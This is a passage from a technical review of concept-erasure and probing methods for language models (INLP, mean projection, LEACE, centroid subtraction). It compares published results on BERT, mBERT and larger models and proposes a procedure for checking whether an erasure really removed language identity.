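Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels, parts of speech and named entities matter for word prediction. The evidence is strongest for coarse parts of speech, where INLP did far more harm than random removal and restoring the labels reversed all of that harm. KL divergence was also much higher after INLP (3.21) than after random removal (0.36). The evidence for dependency labels is much weaker. INLP removed 738 of 768 directions, and almost any removal of that size would ruin the predictions. The random control did nearly as much damage, and restoring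 the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.78%.

A probe could detect phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% that comes from always giving the more common answer, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction. The output layer evidently doesn't need them. Elazar and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that earlier layers might still use them.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero (0.085, p = 0.871). But with only six properties, a correlation would have to be almost 0.9 to reach statistical significance, so this test had little power to detect one. Individual cases, especially phrase boundaries, are more persuasive. Comparing the size of the drops is riskier, because the properties with the largest drops are also those for which INLP removed the most directions. Elazar and colleagues decline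 to rank the properties for this reason.

Amnesic Probing also repeated the experiment with each target word masked, which is closer to how BERT was trained. Accuracy fell from 56.98% to 33.28% when coarse parts of speech were removed, compared with 54.55% after random removal. For dependency labels, INLP's count of removed directions reached 820, which is more than the number of dimensions in the vectors. Accuracy was then exactly 4.67% for both INLP and the random control, the same as when the output layer receives an all-zero vector for every token. Removing phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did.

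Removing coarse part-of-speech information mainly hurt BERT's predictions of function words. With the target word hidden, accuracy fell from 78.01% to 4.28% on conjunctions and from 82.29% to 16.64% on determiners such as "the", but by less than 9 points on nouns. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". Knowing that a hidden word is a determiner narrows the choice to a few words, while knowing that it is a noun still leaves thousands, so losing this information hurts predictions of determiners more.

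### The same experiment with mean projection and LEACE

INLP removes so many directions that these results are hard to interpret. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with mean projection and LEACE. They tested only dependency labels and both sets of part-of-speech tags, because they could not obtain the data for the other three properties. For the three properties they tested, INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions, while mean projection and LEACE each removed 41, 45 and 12.

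The table gives word-prediction accuracy in percent, with KL divergence in brackets, for visible target words.

| Edit | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 |
| INLP | 8.74 (7.97) | 14.60 (6.08) | 72.95 (1.99) |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.67 (8.98) | 4.86 (8.90) | 90.21 (0.47) |
| Mean projection | 79.49 (0.89) | 65.39 (1.63) | 86.87 (0.49) |
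| Random, as many as mean projection | 93.98 (0.28) | 93.85 (0.02) | 94.05 (0.00) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (0.34) | 70.96 (1.06) | 90.18 (0.19) |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.71 (0.02) | 94.01 (0.02) | 93.95 (0.00) |

Random removal hurt more than INLP for dependency labels and fine parts of speech, two of the three properties, so in this rerun INLP gives no evidence that BERT's output layer uses either. For fine parts of speech, this contradicts the original study, in which random removal left an accuracy of 56.47%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in training INLP's classifiers; this time INLP needed more rounds and removed 765 directions instead of 585.

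The random control also removed over 100 more dimensions than INLP did, despite using the same number of directions, which may be why it lowered accuracy more. A vector of 768 numbers has only 768 independent directions, so removing 779 random directions leaves nothing, and removing 765 leaves three dimensions. This explains why accuracy fell to 4.67%, the score for empty vectors, and to 4.86%. INLP's directions overlap, and by the paper's measurements, removing them took only 629 and 617 dimensions from the test vectors.

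Removing any of the three properties with mean projection or LEACE did more damage than the matching random control. With INLP, removing dependency labels did the most damage, but with mean projection and LEACE, removing fine parts of speech did. The newer comparison is fairer because it removes similar numbers of directions for these two properties, 41 and 45.

For dependency labels, accuracy was 79.49% after mean projection and 86.82% after LEACE. Both edits destroy the same information, so the difference must come from where they put the vectors. LEACE moves the vectors less, which makes them easier for BERT's fixed output layer to handle. Some of the damage in amnesic probing is therefore due to displacement rather than lost information. LEACE reduces the damage from displacement but cannot rule it out.

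Beating the random control is also easier when the number of directions is small. Removing 41 random directions left the vectors almost unchanged, with an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.97, compared with 0.83 after mean projection for dependency labels. The control matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the resulting change. That difference in size alone is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap for fine parts of speech, but the 4-point gap between LEACE and its control for coarse parts of speech is less reliable, particularly because the published figures come from a single run.

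Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added a check that a probe for the removed property fails on the edited vectors, and repeated the selectivity control. The next table gives both results in percent.

| Measure | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of most common label | 11.44 | 13.22 | 31.76 |
| Probe, unedited vectors | 76.77 | 90.04 | 92.44 |
| Retrained probe, INLP | 9.73 | 10.79 | 33.91 |
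| Retrained probe, mean projection | 14.33 | 16.66 | 24.06 |
| Retrained probe, LEACE | 14.33 | 16.28 | 25.87 |
| Word prediction with labels restored, INLP | 87.06 | 92.23 | 96.56 |
| Word prediction with labels restored, mean projection | 96.75 | 96.81 | 96.80 |
| Word prediction with labels restored, LEACE | 96.58 | 96.83 | 96.79 |

All three methods removed nearly everything a linear probe could use. After mean projection and LEACE, probes for two properties were still about 3 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The guarantee for these two methods allows this because it applies to loss on the fitting data, not accuracy on new data.

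When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels, word prediction returned to almost 97% after mean projection and LEACE, but to only 87.06% after INLP removed dependency labels. They take this as evidence that the newer methods remove the target property more precisely. The comparison supports this, but the labels alone don't explain the recovery. Adding them required dismantling part of BERT's output module, which cut accuracy to 0.24% for mean projection and dependency labels. Grammatical labels cannot make up for that damage, so training the output layer afterwards must account for much of the recovery. Isolating the labels' effect would require training the output layer in the same way without them.

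The pattern was similar with the target words hidden. Mean projection reduced accuracy from 56.98% to 44.61%, 34.20% and 48.56% for the three properties, while its random controls all stayed above 56%. INLP again reduced accuracy less than random removal did for dependency labels and fine-grained parts of speech.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection because it is faster, and adding LEACE if the controls reveal a problem. Because mean projection is sensitive to outliers, they suggest dropping extreme vectors before computing the means.

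### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Elazar and colleagues held that an ideal intervention would be complete, removing all of the property, and selective, leaving everything else intact. They doubted that an intervention could fully achieve either, because a network may not store parts of speech separately from other properties of a text.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these criteria into scores between 0 and 1. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", in which BERT must choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. The property that should survive the edit was the number of the noun just before the gap, "keys". Two separately trained "validation probes" predicted these properties before and after each edit.

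For a removal, the ideal result is that the probe for the target gives each of its k values the same probability. Completeness is

C = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · d

where d is the total variation distance between the probe's actual probabilities and equal ones. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. Selectivity is 1 minus the distance that the other probe's probabilities moved, divided by the largest distance they could have moved. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an edit that does nothing at all scores badly despite its perfect selectivity.

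At its best setting in BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, giving a reliability of 0.46. RLACE, another linear removal method, did slightly worse. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes a vector across their boundaries so that a singular subject looks plural. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, giving a reliability of 0.83. Canby and colleagues conclude that replacing a property's value is a more reliable way to study a model than removing the property.

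Their completeness score has a weakness that they partly acknowledge. A validation probe is a frozen probe, trained on unedited vectors. Suppose a removal destroys all information about number, and the probe then predicts "singular" with high confidence for every sentence. Because number has two values, d is 0.5 and completeness is 0, even though no information about number remains. INLP's low scores could therefore reflect either information it left behind or the probe's behavior on vectors unlike those it was trained on. Canby and colleagues favor the second kind of explanation. Every English noun has grammatical number, so a vector without number corresponds to no possible sentence, whereas a vector edited from singular to plural corresponds to a sentence about boys.

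*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, follows a similar rule. It applies LEACE only to data about disease symptoms, which a patient may not have, and treats erasure as ill-defined for concepts such as gender and occupation, where the alternative to one value is another. Language identity has the same problem, because every sentence is in some language.

Later work has applied these scores to larger models, but to methods that replace information rather than remove it. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, tested AlterRep on similar agreement sentences. Its completeness was about 0.95 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and nearly 1 in the small model Pythia-70M, but its selectivity was only 0.65 in Llama and 0.32 in Pythia. Their own method, which uses the model's output probabilities instead of a probe, reached a selectivity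 of 0.81 in Llama and 0.85 in Pythia, with a completeness above 0.93 in both. A nearly complete edit can therefore still disturb much else, and how much depends on both the model and the method.

### When a drop is misleading

The most serious objection to amnesic probing is that it can indicate that a model uses a property when it does not. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even if the property has its own separate directions and a linear classifier could predict it perfectly from them. The classifier that INLP trains may still use the task's directions, and INLP then removes information the task needs.

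For example, suppose a positive value on axis 1 means that a sentence contains a negation, and a positive value on axis 2 means that it contradicts another sentence. Four equally common kinds of sentence lie at (1, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (−1, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5). A contradiction classifier that uses only axis 2 is always right and makes no use of negation, so removing axis 1 wouldn't affect it.

A support vector machine for negation, however, depends on the points closest to the boundary, (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), so it learns the slanted direction that joins them. Projecting out this direction sends both points to (0, 0), where the contradiction classifier does no better than chance. Its accuracy falls, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the classifier used negation.

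Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in real text. They trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted property had a constant value, so it could not help with the task, and then applied INLP. When the task was to detect contradictions and the property was the presence of negation words, accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever the two were correlated in the data that INLP used. On two collections of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the property, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial dataset, a classifier that had not used the property became sensitive to it after some rounds of INLP, because the projections had mixed the two kinds of information.

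Canby and colleagues reply that earlier criticism concerned models that researchers had trained further for a task, whereas causal probing studies what a pretrained model already does. They add that the criticism covered only linear removal, so it doesn't discredit edits that replace a value. The second point is fair, but the first is weaker against Kumar and colleagues, who trained encoders for their tasks but kept the task classifiers fixed while they edited the vectors with INLP, just as amnesic probing keeps BERT's output layer fixed.

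The results of Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest another defense, which is to keep amnesic probing but replace INLP. Mean projection works as a replacement in the example, but only because negation and contradiction are uncorrelated there. The mean of the sentences with negation is (1.5, 0) and the mean of the others is (−1.5, 0), so mean projection deletes axis 1 and leaves the contradiction classifier unchanged. If three quarters of the sentences with negation were contradictions and one quarter of the others were, the means would be (1.25, 0.25) and (−1.25, −0.25), and mean projection would also remove part of axis 2.

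This kind of correlation is inherent in word prediction because many words almost always have the same part of speech. Anything that identifies the word "the" also identifies it as a determiner, so an edit that removes the part of speech also removes some information about the word. The random-direction control doesn't detect this problem, but the selectivity control can if it separates the effect of the labels from the effect of retraining.

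### When the absence of a drop is misleading

Amnesic probing can also miss a property that a model needs. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) used a task in which a model reads a sentence and a copy with one noun phrase replaced, then decides whether the second follows from the first. The answer depends on exactly two known features: the relation between the two phrases, such as "dog" and "animal", and whether the context preserves the direction of inference or reverses it, as negation does.

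They used INLP to remove the features from the vectors of several BERT and RoBERTa models trained for such inferences. One RoBERTa model had an accuracy of 79.79% before any removal. Removing either feature changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and removing both changed it by 0.32. Removing the correct answer lowered the model's accuracy by only 1.57 points, although it lowered the accuracy of a probe for the answer by more than 37. In another RoBERTa model, removing the answer lowered accuracy by 16.53 points.

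Rozanova and colleagues think that INLP removed too few directions from vectors that contain a lot of redundant information. In their control experiments, as few as three randomly chosen directions were sometimes enough for the model to keep its original accuracy. Another possible explanation is that the final classifier used nonlinear information, which INLP cannot remove. RoBERTa's standard classifier has a nonlinear hidden layer that would allow this. If the classifier were linear, its 78% accuracy would show that a linear classifier could still recover the answer that INLP had supposedly erased.

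The same doubt applies to the phrase-boundary result, since Elazar and colleagues removed only 22 and 36 directions. In a later survey, Barez and colleagues, including Elazar, state that unchanged performance does not show that a model ignores a property, because redundant representations or other pathways may preserve its behavior. Rozanova and colleagues propose the reverse experiment, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that INLP finds. Accuracy then rose steeply when these directions encoded the answer or the relation between the phrases, but much less clearly when they encoded the type of context.

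### Model behavior and probe behavior

Amnesic probing and centroid subtraction before a frozen probe both edit a vector and pass it to a classifier that cannot adapt. In amnesic probing, the classifier is the model's own output layer, which was trained together with the encoder, so the experiment tests what the model's predictions depend on. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) accordingly describes the outcome of amnesic probing as the change in behavior, not the drop in probe accuracy. In centroid subtraction, the classifier is a probe that a researcher trained after the encoder, and the encoder's own predictions are not used, so the experiment tests what that probe depends on.

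An edit can make a probe useless without harming the model's predictions, as the results for phrase boundaries show. INLP first deletes the directions that a phrase-boundary probe uses, so that probe would give the same answer for every word if applied to the edited vectors. BERT's word predictions from the edited vectors were slightly better than those from the original vectors. Similarly, a word-order probe may fail when the Spanish and Hindi centroids coincide even if mBERT's own predictions don't use the distance between them.

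## Checking the erasure by training a new classifier

A probe's failure on edited vectors is evidence about language identity only if the edit removed language identity. Training a new language classifier on the edited vectors tests this directly. Libovický and colleagues did this in their study of centering, and their result is hard to reconcile with the equal-means theorem.

### Language identification before and after centering

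Each language had 110,000 Wikipedia sentences of at least 20 characters. Of these, 100,000 served both to train the classifier and to compute the centroid, 5,000 were for validation, and 5,000 were for testing. The classifier had about 56,000 parameters, roughly one weight for each combination of 768 vector entries and 73 languages. That leaves no room for a hidden layer, so the classifier was linear. Always guessing the same language would be right 1.4% of the time.

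Besides mean-pooled vectors, they tested the vector of a special marker that mBERT places before every sentence. They also compared several models related to mBERT. UDify is mBERT trained further to analyze the grammar of 75 languages, and DistilmBERT is a six-layer model trained to imitate mBERT. Their own variant, here called adversarial mBERT, was trained further to produce vectors from which a set of classifiers could not identify the language.

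The table gives accuracy in percent at the best layer, both in the 2019 preprint by Libovický and colleagues and in their 2020 paper.

| Vectors | 2019, original | 2019, centered | 2020, original | 2020, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, marker | 93.5 | 86.7 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| mBERT, mean-pooled | 91.9 | 28.5 | 96.0 | 85.3 |
| UDify, mean-pooled | 89.6 | 24.3 | 95.9 | 85.4 |
| Adversarial mBERT, mean-pooled | 23.0 | 24.7 | 95.1 | 85.5 |
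| DistilmBERT, mean-pooled | – | – | 95.3 | 82.6 |
| XLM-R, mean-pooled | – | – | 95.0 | 84.6 |
| Static word embeddings, averaged | – | – | 99.5 | 2.3 |

Static word embeddings give each word the same vector in every sentence. After centering, the new classifier identified the language with 2.3% accuracy, which is chance level for the 44 languages in that experiment, as the theorem predicts. The 99.5% accuracy before centering is not comparable with the other figures, because looking up a sentence's words in the right table already requires knowing its language.

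In the published version, centering lowers accuracy for mBERT by only about 11 points. The paper still says that centering "considerably decreases" accuracy, especially with mean-pooled vectors, the same wording as in the preprint, where accuracy fell by 63 points. It would be fair to call the preprint's drop drastic, but the published figures don't support that description.

The conclusion about adversarial training changed too. According to the preprint, this training dramatically reduced the accuracy of language identification. In the published paper, a classifier still identified the language from mean-pooled vectors 95.1% of the time, and only the marker vector had lost much of its language information.

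### Why 85.3% needs an explanation

If every language has the same centroid, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy can do no better than a constant guess. The centroids were computed from the classifier's own training sentences, so this theorem should apply exactly to those sentences. With 73 equally common languages, the training loss cannot fall below the cross-entropy of a constant guess, which is ln 73, or about 4.29. Yet the trained classifier identified the language of new sentences 85.3% of the time.

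Chance error in the centroids is far too small to explain this. If the centroids had come from a separate sample of n sentences per language, each would differ from the true mean by a random vector. Centering would give every sentence in a language the same error, which a new classifier could learn to recognize. The squared length of this error, in units of the variation within a language, would be about d/n, where d is the number of dimensions. If the vectors of all 73 languages were normally distributed with the same covariance, the best possible classifier would be right about 1.7% of the time with centroids from 100,000 sentences per language and about 3% with 5,000. For it to reach 85%, the centroids would have to come from only about 60 sentences per language.

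A more likely cause is a mismatch between the centroids and the vectors that the classifier received. For example, a program might compute each centroid by averaging all the tokens in a language, which gives long sentences more weight than short ones. Suppose half the sentences have 10 tokens and a value of 1 on some axis, and the other half have 30 tokens and a value of 2. The average over sentences is 1.5, but the average over tokens is 1.75, so subtracting the token average leaves an offset of −0.25. The offset would differ between languages because the relation between sentence length and meaning or grammar differs between them.

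Other choices can cause the same problem. *Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2020) computes centroids for 19 languages from 5,000 Wikipedia sentences each, after deleting all punctuation and excluding the markers at the start and end of the input. These choices are reasonable, but a centroid computed this way is not the mean of a set of vectors that includes those for punctuation or markers.

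Rescaling the vectors after centering can also make the language means differ again. Suppose language A has the centered values −1, −1 and 2, and language B has 1, 1 and −2, so both average zero. Dividing each value by its absolute value gives −1, −1 and 1 for A, and 1, 1 and −1 for B. The means are now −1/3 and 1/3, and a linear classifier can use the difference.

Even a tiny offset may be enough for a new classifier to tell two languages apart, because its accuracy depends on the gap between them relative to the spread within each. If two languages are 0.01 apart on an axis where each has a standard deviation of 0.002, a cut-off halfway between them is right 99% of the time. If they are 1 apart on an axis where each has a standard deviation of 10, it is right only 52% of the time. With 768 dimensions, some direction may well have very little spread.

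All the mean-pooled results changed between the two versions of the paper, including those before centering, while the results for the marker vector stayed the same to three decimal places. Libovický and colleagues must therefore have recalculated the mean-pooled results in a different way. But mean pooling can't fully explain why accuracy is so far above chance, since the marker vector's 86.7% is just as far above it. Even the preprint's 28.5% is about 20 times the 1.4% that guessing achieves.

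The appendix of the published paper adds another inconsistency. It lists the accuracy for centered marker vectors from mBERT as 90.8% on the validation sentences and 86.7% on the test sentences. With 365,000 sentences in each set, chance would account for a difference of about 0.1 points. The figures may come from different runs or different versions of the program.

Neither version of the paper explains why accuracy stayed so high, and the cause remains unknown. Rerunning the released code and computing each language's mean after centering could narrow it down. If the means are not zero, the centroids don't match the vectors. Otherwise, the problem must lie in a later step, such as rescaling, or in the classifier's training.

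Until someone finds the cause, the classifier's 85.3% accuracy cannot show how much language information correct centering leaves behind. Libovický and colleagues argue that centering counts as removal because accuracy fell, even though centering also, in a sense, adds information about the language. But the fall reflects both what centering removed and what it added. If the centroids didn't match the vectors, the classifier may have recognized offsets that the subtraction created, and 85.3% would then overstate how well it could identify the language from correctly centered vectors.

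### Evidence that meaning survived

Centering made it easier to retrieve a sentence's translation by looking for the nearest vector. This was true for mBERT and XLM-R, and accuracy also rose from 60.0% to 77.0% for DistilmBERT, from 31.4% to 56.4% for UDify, and from 11.3% to 49.6% for static word embeddings. Retrieval would have become worse if centering had destroyed most of the meaning in the vectors.

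These retrieval gains can occur even when a classifier can still identify the language. Retrieval uses all dimensions of the vectors at once, so a small leftover offset between languages hardly affects which sentence is closest. But a trained classifier can give a large weight to the one direction where that offset stands out.

However, retrieval requires only a rough match in meaning. Libovický and colleagues also tried to predict how much correction a machine translation would need from the similarity between the vectors of the source sentence and its translation. With centered mBERT vectors, the correlation was 0.005. A neural network trained to make the same prediction from the two vectors reached 0.419. The vectors therefore contained relevant information that their similarity after centering did not reflect.

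### Frozen and retrained language probes

The more recent *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) used both a frozen and a retrained probe for language identity. It studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, R1-Distill-7B and GLM-Z1-9B. Unlike mBERT, these models generate text. They received mathematics problems in eleven languages, and the representation was the vector of the last token in each problem.

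Punglia and colleagues computed the mean vector of each language from 7,500 competition problems and their machine translations. They derived up to ten directions from these eleven means, which can span no more than ten. They then removed these directions from the vectors of 250 grade-school problems in MGSM, a separate collection with professional translations. Removing all ten is the same as mean projection.

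To measure the effect, they trained linear classifiers to recognize the language of the MGSM problems. In each of five rounds, they trained on 200 problems and tested on the other 50, keeping all translations of a problem in the same set. Every problem appears in every language, so neither the frozen nor the retrained probe could identify a language by its topics, which might be possible with Wikipedia sentences.

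The next table gives accuracy in percent at one middle layer of each model. The last column gives the lowest accuracy of any retrained probe across all the layers, edit strengths and numbers of directions tested. On unedited vectors, every probe was 100% accurate.

| Model | Frozen, language means removed | Frozen, unlabeled directions removed | Frozen, random directions removed | Retrained, lowest |
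|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 | 99.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 18.6 | 100.0 | 99.71 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.85 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 29.1 | 100.0 | 99.93 |

The retrained probes show that the edit removed almost no language identity from the three models that seemed to have lost much of it when tested with the frozen probes. Probes trained on shuffled language labels, which give a practical estimate of chance, scored about 9%.

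Punglia and colleagues also built a second set of directions from the differences between translations of the same problem. Unlike the differences between eleven means, these can span more than ten dimensions. Retrained probes still succeeded after 100 of these directions were removed. In R1-Distill-7B, the frozen probe was more accurate after removing 100 directions (99.5%) than after removing ten (92.5%), so a frozen probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how much information an edit has removed.

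The retrained probes' results are compatible with the equal-means theorem because the language means came from the competition problems, while the probes were trained and tested on MGSM. The edit makes the means coincide for the competition problems, but not necessarily for MGSM, which differs in difficulty and style of translation. At middle layers, the ten directions accounted for only 24% to 45% of the squared difference between MGSM translations. The theorem would apply directly if the language means had come from the same MGSM vectors as the probes' training data. An edit fitted on one kind of text may therefore leave language easy to recognize in another.

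Punglia and colleagues also tried shrinking the vectors along the chosen directions by 25%, 50% or 75%. A new linear classifier can compensate by increasing its weights along those directions, so shrinking by less than 100% cannot achieve linear erasure.

The two controls in the table help explain why the frozen probes failed. Removing random directions had no effect, so the number of missing directions alone was not the cause. The other control removed unlabeled directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), which uses no language labels and finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. Removing these damaged the frozen probes about as much as removing the language means did, and slightly more in two models.

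Punglia and colleagues conclude that a frozen probe's failure does not distinguish directions based on language from other directions with high variance. But the PCA control was computed from vectors in eleven languages, so some of its high-variance directions probably reflect language too. The random control, by contrast, removes too little. In Qwen2.5-7B, even 100 random directions accounted for only 2.8% of the difference between translations of competition problems, compared with 47.9% for ten directions based on translation differences.

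### What nonlinear classifiers recover

A nonlinear classifier may recover an erased property even when a retrained linear one cannot. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured this for LEACE, which they used as a baseline for their own erasure method. They applied LEACE to three collections of English data and then trained neural networks to recover the erased property.

The first collection contains 21,996 words from GloVe, a set of static word embeddings, each labelled as associated with men, women or neither. The second, Bias in Bios, contains 399,423 short biographies labelled by gender and occupation and represented by vectors from English BERT. The third, DIAL, contains 176,000 tweets, with vectors from an encoder trained for sentiment. Its "race" label records whether a tweet is in African-American English or Standard American English.

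| Data and erased property | Constant guess | Original vectors | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, two gender categories | 50.0 | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| GloVe, three gender categories | 33.3 | 100.0 | 81.1 |
| Bias in Bios, gender | 53.5 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| DIAL, variety of English | 50.0 | 88.0 | 84.5 |

The values are accuracies in percent. LEACE removed two of GloVe's 300 dimensions, one of BERT's 768, and one of the 300 in the DIAL vectors. In the biographies, this lowered a neural network's accuracy in recognizing gender by less than one percentage point.

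LEACE did make the property harder to learn. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured this with minimum description length, which reflects how much effort a classifier needs to reach a given performance. For gender in the biographies, it rose from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits. A researcher who gives a neural network too few examples or too little training could therefore wrongly conclude that the property has been erased.

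None of these collections is multilingual, so the figures don't show how well a neural network would recognize Spanish or Hindi after LEACE. The tweets are the closest case, because the erased label is a variety of English. Differences between whole languages are usually larger, which should give a nonlinear classifier more information to use, but this is an argument by analogy that these figures don't test.

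The same vectors would reveal at least as much after centroid subtraction as after LEACE. To see why, let Q be the matrix for mean projection, which maps every centroid to the same point, so that Qμ_j = Qμ. Applying it to a centered vector gives

Q(x − μ_j) = Qx − Qμ

Applying the mean projection to a centered vector gives the mean-projected vector minus a constant that is the same for all groups. Anyone with the centered vectors can therefore compute the mean-projected ones without knowing the labels. Mean projection and LEACE preserve the same information, so any property that a neural network can recover after LEACE can also be recovered after centroid subtraction. The centered vectors may contain more information, since they keep the variation along the directions that the projections delete.

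Stronger erasure is possible, but it also removes other useful information. Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, applied after LEACE, reduced accuracy in predicting gender from the biographies to 54.1%, close to that of a constant guess. However, it kept only 50 of 768 dimensions, and accuracy in predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 54.1%, compared with 79.8% after LEACE alone. Keeping 150 dimensions gave 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for occupation.

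### A checking procedure

These results suggest a procedure for checking an erasure. It starts with three separate sets of sentences: one for computing the centroids, one for training new classifiers, and one for testing them. All three should contain the same kinds of text, preferably translations of the same sentences, so that differences in topic do not affect the centroids. The tokenization, layer, pooling method and treatment of punctuation must be identical throughout.

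Computing centroids from the training and test sentences together can push accuracy below chance. After subtraction, each language's mean over the two sets combined is exactly zero. If a language's training sentences average slightly above zero along some direction, its test sentences must average slightly below zero, so the pattern the classifier learns in training is reversed in the test set.

Each centroid has to be computed from a large set of sentences. One can test whether the set is large enough by randomly splitting the sentences of a single language into two imaginary languages, subtracting a separate centroid from each, and training a classifier to tell them apart. The original vectors contain no information about this split, so any accuracy above chance comes from the subtraction. For normally distributed vectors with 768 dimensions, the best possible accuracy is about 52% with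 100,000 sentences per centroid, 61% with 5,000, and 97% with 100.

The next step is to train a new linear classifier on the centered vectors and report both its loss and its accuracy. Training the same classifier on shuffled labels gives a reference for chance. Running the test once with centroids from the classifier's own training sentences checks the program. Each language's mean should then be zero apart from rounding, and the training loss should not fall below that of a constant guess. In the experiment with 73 languages, a training loss well below 4.29 would have been a warning. If the edit is meant for other kinds of text, the classifier should be retrained and tested on those too.

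The linear test cannot detect differences in spread or shape, so a newly trained neural network should follow it. The network's accuracy on centered vectors should be compared with its accuracy on the original vectors and on vectors edited with LEACE, which can't add information about the language. If the network does better on centered vectors than on the original ones, the subtraction has probably added information. If it does better on centered vectors than on the LEACE-edited ones, the subtraction may have added information about language, or the variation that LEACE deletes may carry some. The test with imaginary languages can help to distinguish these two explanations.

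To tell whether a frozen probe fails because of language or only because the vectors have moved, researchers need a random control of equal size. For centroid subtraction, the control shifts all the vectors of a language in one random direction, by the same distance as the real edit. For a projection, removing the same number of random directions usually changes the vectors too little, as the experiments on BERT and Qwen2.5-7B showed. The control should change the vectors by the same average squared distance as the real edit, which may require removing more directions or choosing ones with higher variance.

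Finally, another test has to show that the edit left other useful information intact. For a projection, one can retrain a probe for a property that varies within each language, such as topic or tense. This test is useless for centroid subtraction, which moves every vector in a language by the same amount, so a linear probe retrained on that language can adjust its constant term and perform exactly as before. The test has to cross languages instead, for example by training a topic probe on centered Spanish sentences and testing it on centered Hindi ones, or by retrieving translations.

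## Frozen probes for word order and other typological properties

Choenni and Shutova (2022) used centroid subtraction to study grammar in *Investigating Language Relationships in Multilingual Sentence Encoders*, which combines experiments from their two 2020 preprints. They trained probes to predict typological properties such as dominant word order, subtracted centroids from the vectors, and tested the probes again without retraining them. Accuracy fell to about chance. They concluded that mBERT and XLM-R store typological properties largely in the relative positions of the languages, and that languages with the same property share the encoding. Both encoders gave similar results, but simple geometry predicts most of these results for any language-level property, even a meaningless one.

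### Twenty-five properties and seven pairs of languages

The 25 properties come from WALS, which gives each a code. Thirteen concern word order, such as the order of subject, object and verb (81A). Five concern nouns and pronouns, such as whether a language has a definite article (37A), five concern verbs, and two concern simple clauses, such as how a language forms yes-or-no questions (116A). For each property, a sentence's label is its language's value.

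The languages form seven pairs of close relatives: Russian and Ukrainian, Danish and Swedish, Czech and Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, Hindi and Marathi, Macedonian and Bulgarian, and Italian and French. Choenni and Shutova trained each probe on the first language of every pair and tested it on the second. They wanted the probe to have seen languages similar to the test languages without being able to simply recognize them. WALS lacks some values, so some tasks used fewer pairs.

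The data were 10,000 random sentences per language from Tatoeba, a public collection of example sentences. The probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units; a linear probe did slightly worse. A tenth of the test sentences were used to decide when to stop training, so the test languages had some influence on the probes.

Besides mBERT and XLM-R, the study covered LASER, which was trained to translate, and XLM, which was trained partly on sentences paired with their translations. The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores, which weight rare and common values equally and reach 1 when every answer is correct.

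| Property | LASER | mBERT | XLM | XLM-R | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of subject, object and verb (81A) | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.462 |
| Definite articles (37A) | 0.864 | 0.957 | 0.830 | 0.997 | 0.199 |
| Verbs that change form completely, as in "go" and "went" (79A) | 0.456 | 0.940 | 0.646 | 0.978 | 0.400 |
| Order of genitive and noun (86A) | 0.763 | 0.811 | 0.757 | 0.820 | 0.166 |
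| Order of subject and verb (82A) | 0.429 | 0.352 | 0.449 | 0.368 | 0.363 |
| Position of question particles (92A) | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.231 | 0.206 | 0.285 |

For the last column, Choenni and Shutova replaced the encoders' weights with random numbers. The probe then gave the most common value every time, which shows that it cannot solve the tasks by itself. However, an encoder that kept languages apart without representing any grammar could also beat this baseline.

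### What the probes may have recognized

Accuracy for a single language was usually close to 0% or 100%. With mBERT, the probe for negative words after the verb (143F) was right for 100% of Ukrainian sentences and 0.3% of French ones. Choenni and Shutova take this as evidence that the probe relies on a component that is the same in every sentence of a language. The results hardly changed when they repeated the tests of question-related properties with only questions as input.

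The same pattern would appear if the probe matched each test language to the most similar training language and repeated that language's label. The order of genitive and noun allows a check, because Choenni and Shutova list the labels for this task. Polish is the only test language whose label differs from that of its partner, Czech. Polish puts the genitive after the noun, while Czech has no dominant order. The mBERT probe was right for at least 96% of the sentences in each of the other five test languages and for none of the Polish ones. The probes for the other three encoders were right for less than 10% of the Polish sentences.

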